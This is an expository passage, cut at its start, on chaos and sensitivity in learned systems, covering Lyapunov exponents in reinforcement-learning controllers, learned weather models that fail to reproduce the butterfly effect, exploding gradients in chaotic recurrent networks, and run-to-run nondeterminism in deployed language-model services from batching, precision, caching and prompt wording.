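Chaos in the continuous loop did not predict worse answers in ordinary sampling once problem difficulty was taken into account. On 4,000 multiplications, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic, but those problems were also harder. After adjustment for difficulty, accuracy was 0.15 points higher on the chaotic prompts, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. In a second test, slight steering switched the loop between chaotic and non-chaotic for 508 of 1,000 prompts. Accuracy was 0.36 points higher in the chaotic state, also within the margin of error.

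## Experiments on learned controllers and weather models

A learned controller and the machine it controls form a loop, so both affect how a small difference grows. Suppose $s$ is the machine's distance from its target. In each step the machine multiplies this distance by $a$, and the controller adds the correction $-ks$:

$$s'=(a-k)\,s .$$

If $a=1$, the machine alone keeps differences the same size. A controller with $k=0.5$ halves them at each step, but one with $k=2.5$ overcorrects and multiplies them by −1.5, like gradient descent with too large a step size. If $a=1.1$, the machine alone is unstable, but a controller with $k=0.6$ stabilizes it. The loop's stability therefore depends on the machine as well as on the controller's sensitivity.

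### Simulated robots

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured Lyapunov exponents for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy, the rule that turns a state into an action, to collect more reward. The seven tasks, all in a deterministic simulator, ranged from steering a point mass to making a two-legged walker run. For each task, they trained three policies with each of the algorithms SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3.

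To estimate the exponents, they tracked perpendicular displacements of $10^{-4}$, one for each dimension of the state, and reset them every 10 steps. They did this for 1,000 steps from each of 20 starting states.

With a controller that took no action, the largest exponent was zero in every task. SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents in the point-mass task and in two tasks with a pole on a cart, while Dreamer V3 produced positive ones. The physics was the same for all three, so the difference must come from the policies. In the four tasks with a walker or a running "cheetah", all three algorithms produced positive exponents.

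The zero exponent without action is weaker evidence about the walker's body, because a walker that does nothing presumably collapses and stays down, never reaching the upright states where a body is hardest to stabilize. But standing and walking do not require chaos, since a controller could in principle hold one posture or repeat one regular gait.

Young and Pugeault call a system chaotic if its largest exponent is positive and the sum of all its exponents is negative. Some unbounded systems also meet this definition, such as the map $x'=2x$ combined with a second variable that shrinks tenfold at each step. However, in their plots, the pole controlled by Dreamer V3 kept moving irregularly within a region of high reward, which is good numerical evidence for chaos in the strict sense.

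They also computed an exponent for the sequence of rewards. It was negative in the point-mass and pole tasks, even under Dreamer V3, so a controller can move unpredictably near its target and still collect a reliable reward. It was positive for the walker and the cheetah. In one test, they tilted a walker's torso by at most 0.0005 degrees before a SAC policy took control. The runs separated clearly after about 50 steps, and the total reward varied widely. They found an exponent of 0.161 per step for Dreamer V3 on the same task, at which a difference would grow about 3,000-fold in 50 steps.

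### A penalty on separating futures

Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict what will happen next. Young and Pugeault had this model generate three possible futures from the same state and penalized the variance between them during training. The highest possible reward in each task is 1,000.

| Task | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty | Reward without penalty | Reward with penalty |
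|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Pole, balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Pole, swing up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, stand | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walk | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, run | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks but became negative only for the point mass. In the walking task, a small difference took 4.9 steps to double instead of 4.3.

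With random noise added to every observation, the penalized policies did better in four of six tasks, including swinging up the pole, where the penalty had raised the exponent, but not standing, where it had lowered the exponent most. The lower exponent is therefore probably not the main reason for the improvement. The penalty may instead keep the robot in states whose future the learned model can predict. Kuehn and Wöhrer's work on an exponent penalty for classifiers also did not show that lower exponents improve accuracy under attack.

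### When the return becomes a rough function of the policy

Chaos in the loop can also make a policy hard to train. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the return, a sum of rewards $r_t$ in which later rewards count for less:

$$J=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t .$$

In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) studied how smoothly a policy's discounted return depends on its parameters, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

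Suppose that a parameter changes by $\delta$ and that the states then separate like $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the largest exponent of the loop. The discounted difference in reward at time $t$ is at most proportional to $\delta(\gamma e^{\lambda})^t$. If

$$\lambda<-\ln\gamma ,$$

these differences shrink over time, and the return changes by at most a constant times $\delta$. If $\lambda$ is larger, they grow until the states are about as far apart as they can get, at time $T=\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$. By then the discount is

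$$\gamma^T=\delta^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}<1 ,$$

so the return can change by an amount proportional to $\delta^{\alpha}$. A function that varies this strongly at every scale has no slope, and its graph can be fractal.

At the common value $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold $-\ln\gamma$ is about 0.01, and every positive exponent in the table exceeds it. For an exponent of 0.161, $\alpha$ is 0.062. Halving the largest possible change in the return then requires a parameter change more than 60,000 times smaller. At $\gamma=0.8$ the threshold is 0.22, so the return would be smooth, but the controller would plan hardly more than a few steps ahead.

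The theorem limits how rough the return can be but does not prove that it is rough. Wang and colleagues note that a constant reward gives a smooth return however chaotic the loop is, so they also measured the roughness for policies with random weights. The return was smooth for a simple pendulum. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint, they estimated $\alpha\approx0.43$ at $\gamma=0.9$. The return of a simulated hopping robot was almost a straight line at $\gamma=0.8$ but jagged at $\gamma=0.99$.

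These curves cannot be fractal at every scale if the simulated physics is smooth, because each is a sum of only 1,000 terms. But roughness at the scale of a training step is enough to mislead a method that follows the slope. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) restates the theorem, describes positive exponents as typical of continuous control, and shows rough returns in several other simulated tasks.

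### Weather models that amplify too little

A weather model should amplify small differences, because the atmosphere does. In ordinary chaos, the growth rate does not depend on the size of the error, so halving the initial error always extends the forecast by the same amount of time. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) contrasts this with the "real butterfly effect" in flows with many scales of motion, where smaller errors grow faster. Suppose the last doubling of an error takes one day and each earlier doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one after it. The doublings then take at most $1/(1-0.9)=10$ days in total, however small the initial error.

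Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked for this effect in Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on 39 years of reconstructed weather. They ran five forecasts whose starting states differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. After three days, the variance of the winds between the forecasts was only 3.1 times its initial value. This variance was roughly 100,000 times smaller than in ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of the atmosphere, so typical wind differences were about 300 times too small.

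Pangu-Weather did much better with differences of the usual size. ICON's variance after three days was then only 1.9 times as large as Pangu-Weather's, and the two models' forecasts were about equally accurate.

In 2026 Selz and Craig tested six learned models, including Pangu-Weather, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, small differences did not grow faster. In others they did, but the growth was spread over the map instead of following rain and storms. In two models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the faster growth disappeared when they ran the models on a CPU instead of a GPU. It had come from numerical noise larger than the differences being tested, the same problem that produced false exponents in Jones's early runs.

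With ICON, the limit on useful forecasts was 12 to 13 days, by the error threshold that Selz and Craig chose. The models without noise showed no limit. A planner who used one of these models to judge the value of better observations would conclude that forecasts could be extended indefinitely. Everyday forecasts are less affected, because the butterfly effect dominates only once the initial uncertainty falls to about a tenth of its present level.

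Newer models designed to produce many possible forecasts have not clearly solved the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over time, as they should. But at scales of about 400 kilometres, a version of NeuralGCM started with far too little variance and did not show the expected rapid growth. The other three started with about as much variance at that scale as the conventional forecasts, so they offered little test of growth from tiny errors.

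### Missing scales in the training data

Selz and Craig suspect that the failure comes from the training data, whose errors are far larger than the tiny differences in their tests. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found the same failure in networks trained on simulations, which contain no observation errors. They attribute it to coarse data that leave out small, fast motions.

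Their clearest experiment used a simplified atmosphere, the two-scale Lorenz 96 system, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained networks of the same design on different parts of the data. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, was still chaotic, but its Lyapunov exponent was about eight times too small, and small errors grew no faster than large ones. A network trained on all the data roughly reproduced the true exponent and the rapid early growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the first network's. The first network had learned the average effect of the fast variables without their rapidly growing errors.

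Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. Conventional models quickly fail at this because reversing friction and mixing makes small errors grow rapidly. A network trained on real weather data remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This is further evidence that it had learned a smoother system than the atmosphere.

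Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. It comes in versions with different time steps, and switching from the 24-hour to the 1-hour version made small differences grow rapidly but cut the range of skilful forecasts from 9.3 to 2.0 days. This comparison is less clear because the 1-hour version has to run 24 times as often. *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud* (2026) found that a weather model did worse when it was run on its own forecasts than when it predicted the same later time directly, so part of the drop in range may come from accumulated model errors. The 1-hour version also produced too much variation at the smallest scales, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the rapid growth of small differences is the real butterfly effect.

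### Exploding gradients

Even with complete data, a chaotic system is hard to learn. In *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) proved that a recurrent network with a chaotic attractor has gradients that grow without limit as the training sequence gets longer. To find how an early state affects a later error, the training program multiplies the Jacobians of all the steps between them. The same product defines the Lyapunov exponent, so the product grows exponentially when the exponent is positive. For the Lorenz system, whose exponent is about 0.9, the product exceeds $10^{19}$ after 50 units of time.

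Networks that settle into a stable fixed point or cycle have bounded gradients, but they cannot reproduce chaos. For example, the state of Laurent and von Brecht's chaos-free network always goes to zero without input. An LSTM can be chaotic, but its gates do not prevent its gradients from exploding. Clipping shortens a gradient that is too long, but it does not solve the problem because the most strongly amplified terms still determine the gradient's direction.

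Mikhaeil and colleagues instead reset the network's state at intervals during training, using a state computed from the data. This brings the network back to the true trajectory and cuts the product of Jacobians. They suggest an interval of

$$\tau=\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda},$$

the time in which a small error doubles. On Lorenz's equations, an LSTM reproduced the shape of the motion well with a reset every 30 steps, but not with one every 5 or 200. If resets are too frequent, the network never has to learn the longer-term motion, and if they are too rare, the gradients explode. The suggested interval also worked well for temperature records and brain recordings. Dividing the data into pieces of the same length without resetting the state to the data did not work, nor did clipping alone.

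The learned weather models largely avoid exploding gradients by training on short forecasts. Pangu-Weather trains on a single step and NeuralGCM on five days. If errors double about once a day, they grow only about 32-fold in five days. But accurate short forecasts do not guarantee the right long-run behaviour. Suppose a model replaces the logistic map $x'=4x(1-x)$ with

$$x'=3.83\,x(1-x).$$

The model's one-step error is never more than 0.043, but from almost every starting point it settles into a cycle of about 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. Its Lyapunov exponent is negative, whereas the true exponent is $\ln2$. Small differences between forecasts would therefore eventually shrink, making an unpredictable future appear certain. This low sensitivity is an error in a model of a chaotic system, though it would be welcome in a controller.

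## Differences between repeated runs of deployed language models

Sending the same prompt to a language-model service twice often produces two different texts, even with greedy decoding. Each computation is repeatable, but a server processes many requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines traced most of the variation in output to these changes in batch size.

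The size of the batch matters because it affects how a chip divides its work. Each processor core can compute whole sums by itself when there are many requests. With only a few, some cores would be idle, so the program splits each long sum among several cores and then combines the partial results. This adds the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

A program is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Thinking Machines achieved this by always dividing a sum in the same way. For example, when attention combines 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary program may use four parts of 250 or some other number of parts, depending on how many cores are free. The modified program always uses three parts of 256 and one of 232.

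To test the change, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights, using greedy decoding. The ordinary program produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant program, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. Since only the arithmetic had changed, this is strong evidence that batching caused the differences. The batch-invariant program was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with a smaller model.

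### Precision and long reasoning

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much such rounding differences affect test scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, covering every combination of two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated this in the number formats BF16, FP16 and FP32, which keep 7, 10 and 23 binary digits after the leading one, respectively.

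The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The DeepSeek model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the Qwen model does not.

| Model | Measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | accuracy (points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | answer length (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
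| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | accuracy (points) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | answer length (tokens) | 211 | 48 | 0 |

The nine-point standard deviation is large partly because the test is small. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so nine points is less than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, although more than 90 per cent of its outputs differed between configurations, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32.

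Rounding affects long reasoning most because a longer output has more tokens that could change. If one token in 5,000 is so nearly tied with the runner-up that rounding changes it, a 500-token answer has a 10 per cent chance of changing and a 10,000-token answer has an 86 per cent chance. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two leading tokens were often closer in probability in reasoning models, which makes rounding more likely to change each token.

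A model needs roughly twice as much memory and time in full FP32 as in BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore proposed storing the weights in 16 bits and converting each to 32 bits just before use. This used 34 per cent less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4 per cent of the texts differed.

The researchers argue that rounding also makes scores less reproducible when the model samples its tokens at random, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they averaged 16 random runs on the 30 problems, the DeepSeek model's average varied between configurations by 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. Random sampling alone can give such an average a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points. With 64 runs, FP32 varied more than BF16.

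### Caches and serving software

Like batching, prefix caching can make an answer depend on the state of the server. Many servers keep the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the next request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this caching with 80 tasks in which a model called software tools over several turns. The server handled one request at a time, so batching could not affect the results.

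With caching off, two runs of all the tasks matched in every token and every reported probability in each of ten set-ups. With caching on, between 9 and 78 per cent of the tasks proceeded differently when the run was repeated. Restoring the cache to its earlier state made the runs identical again, so the server was still deterministic, but its answers depended on the stored results as well as the user's request.

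The share of tasks on which cached and uncached runs differed rose from 37 per cent with 16-bit weights to 83 per cent with 4-bit weights. Near-ties between tokens became only slightly more common with the coarser weights, but the effect of caching on the logit margin grew several-fold. The increase disappeared when the same 4-bit weights were run through the 16-bit arithmetic, so it came mostly from larger rounding differences rather than from more frequent near-ties.

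The choice of serving program can matter more than any of this. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared six such programs running the same models on the same chip. The DeepSeek model from the table above solved 78.5 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9 per cent with Ollama. Most of that gap came from Ollama adding a start marker to the prompt and penalizing repeated words by default, not from rounding. Removing the penalty raised accuracy by 11.7 percentage points, and removing the marker by 7.4.

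Once the prompts and settings matched, smaller score differences of up to a few points remained, in no consistent direction. One program broke exact ties between tokens by taking whichever one its parallel cores happened to deliver, while the reference program always took the lowest-numbered token. Making the first program use the reference program's rule lowered its score on 198 science questions by 3.5 points, or seven questions.

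### What users of live services see

In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested seven commercial models as a customer would. He used each model through two routes, such as its developer's own service and a cloud company's, giving 14 deployments. Each deployment received the same 70 prompts five times a day on two days. The prompts asked whether documents for a blood glucose meter met a regulatory requirement. All 14 deployments returned differing text for at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one verdict, such as "Satisfied" or "Not satisfied".

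These are some of the results from the first day, as the number of prompts out of 70 with any difference among the five runs:

| Model and route | Verdict | Cited passages | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
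| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |

A zero here means only that five runs agreed. On each day, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five runs of each prompt, but its verdict on one or two prompts changed between the first day and the second, even though the model name stayed the same.

The table does not isolate the effect of rounding. Eight of the 14 deployments did not accept a temperature of zero, and according to Google's documentation its four ignore the setting, so ordinary random sampling could explain all the variation in those 12. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 both accepted the setting and answered without a reasoning phase. Its differences should not come from sampling, but batching, caching, a mixture of chips or a difference in software could each cause them, and a customer cannot see which of these occurred. A change between days could also come from an unannounced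 update to the model. Suzuki does not attribute the variation to any cause.

A service may accept a setting without applying it as the user expects. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that a cloud service for Gemini 3 Pro gave nearly identical runs at a temperature of 0.7 because it applied the temperature fully only if the user also changed a second sampling setting.

Finding the cause requires control of the server. Suzuki did this with an open model, Gemma 4, by sending it the same 70 prompts from eight senders at once. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs were identical to the others for the same prompt. With it off, the text varied for 58 prompts and the verdict for 5. Batching can therefore change a verdict, but this test didn't measure how often it does so in commercial services.

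### Changes of wording and format

Running a model repeatedly on the same prompt does not measure how it responds to a slightly different one. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose the 20 most important genes from the same data under two similarly worded instructions. Some models gave very stable lists when the wording stayed the same, but their lists for the two wordings had little in common.

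*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how the answers of an older model, GPT-4o mini, varied with temperature and prompt wording. At a temperature of zero, the number of distinct answers was 24 per cent of the number of runs when the prompt stayed the same and 57 per cent when its wording changed slightly. At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run gave a new answer even when the prompt stayed the same.

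In 2023, Sclar and colleagues measured how much language models' accuracy changes when only the format of the prompt changes, such as its separators, capital letters and spacing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that in the most extreme case, the accuracy of one Llama 2 model differed by 76 percentage points between formats. For GPT-3.5, the largest gap was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4.

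Newer models are still sensitive to how a prompt is written. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by roughly 2 per cent, and that rewordings changed scores enough to change the ranking of the leading models. These figures don't show how much models have improved, because a loss from typing errors is not comparable with the largest gap between formats.

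Part of the measured sensitivity to the prompt comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, without using a written answer. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged whether the written answers were right. Mathematics scores were already stable under automatic scoring, because the scoring program recognized equivalent ways of writing an answer.

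Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. Their conclusion holds better for average scores than for individual answers. They also had people check the answers to 300 questions, 50 from each of six tests, under all 12 prompt templates. For 27 per cent of the questions, and 48 per cent of the hardest science questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, as they do between networks from nearly identical training runs.

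*The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes publishing the worst and best accuracy over many rewordings alongside the usual score. This would be more informative than a single number, but some of the range would be noise. If chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of one point, the worst of 12 scores will average about 1.6 points below the mean even if wording has no effect.

### Consistent and varying errors

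A model that fails may fail in the same way every time or differently from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two with a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and the variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. The term "error-incoherence" refers to the variance's share of the total error.

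Suppose a programming task has one automatic test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the model's code passes in 90 per cent of runs, the average squared error is 0.1. The squared bias is $0.1^2=0.01$ and the variance is 0.09, so variance makes up 90 per cent of the error. If the code never passes, all of the error is bias.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The share of variance was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning. Because those questions are harder, the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs had a clearly higher share of variance, although their accuracy was about the same. On easy questions, the share fell as the Qwen3 models got larger. On the hardest questions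 it stayed level or rose with model size, but that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts.

Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of very capable systems on hard tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The tests support this only indirectly. All the main measurements used tasks with a known right answer, and the researchers expect bias to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. A system could also pursue the same goal by different methods in each run, which would look like variance in a test that scores the methods.

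They describe language models as dynamical systems, but variance under random sampling is not in itself evidence of chaos. Consider the rule

$$x_{t+1}=\tfrac12x_t+\xi_t ,$$

where $\xi_t$ is a fresh random number at every step. Two runs with different random numbers never settle on the same values, however long they last. Yet if both runs use the same random numbers, any difference between their starting points halves at each step. The Lyapunov exponent is $\ln\tfrac12\approx-0.69$, so the system is stable and the variance comes entirely from the draws. The chaotic logistic map is the opposite case, with no variance between runs from the same start.

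A test for sensitivity would give two runs the same random numbers and slightly different starting states. Hägele and colleagues instead changed the random numbers and, in the multiple-choice tests, also the worked examples in the prompt. Longer reasoning involves more random draws. If nothing corrects their effects, the variance can build up steadily, as in a random walk, without exponential growth. The researchers mention this accumulation as a possible reason for their result but did not test any mechanism.

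### The dispute over deterministic inference

Thinking Machines regards differences between identical requests as a fault that engineers should fix. Exact repetition lets engineers reproduce a bug and see what a repair changed, and it also helps with audits. When Suzuki moved his batch-invariant system to another type of chip, 30 of 650 verdicts changed although the prompts were identical, and he could list every one. If the system's outputs had already varied between runs, an auditor could not have separated these changes from the usual variation. Suzuki's employer sells such a system, but the comparison does not depend on that. He also notes that a reproducible system can give the same wrong assessment every time.

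Exact reproducibility is also useful in reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates a model's answers and another computes the updates. If the two programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, so the updates are calculated for a model that is not quite the one that wrote the answers. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the reward collapsed partway through training. Making both programs produce bit-identical results prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction for the mismatch.

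Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a single deterministic answer hides the range of answers a language model can give. ("Chaos" in their title refers to random variation.) In their strongest example, a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt in 1 per cent of random runs. Repeated tests with greedy decoding may never produce that answer, while 300 random runs would have a 95 per cent chance of producing it at least once. They would rather services kept the distribution and meaning of answers stable, though they accept that bit-for-bit repetition is valuable for debugging and some audits.

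Their objection is a sound criticism of testing with greedy decoding alone, but it does not justify keeping rounding differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a fixed seed controls the random draws, while batch-invariant arithmetic controls the rounding. A tester who uses both can run the model with 300 different seeds and get 300 varied answers that anyone with the same set-up can reproduce. Rounding is also a poor way to explore a model's possible answers. In the Feynman test, the two continuations must have had almost equal probabilities for rounding to reverse their order, so random sampling would have produced them about equally often, but rounding produced one 992 times and the other 8 times.

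The main remaining problem is that making output repeatable slows the system down. Suzuki's test with eight senders took 18 per cent longer with batch invariance. In *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed exact repetition to a batch of ten ordinary ones cut the speed of the whole batch by 56 per cent. As *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes it, *LLM-42* addresses this by generating text in the ordinary way, verifying it afterwards and redoing any part that fails, so the slowdown mostly affects the requests that need exact repetition. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shapes of the computations and leaves the fast arithmetic in place. On three large models, it produced the same text every time and was between 15 and 324 per cent faster than batch-invariant serving.
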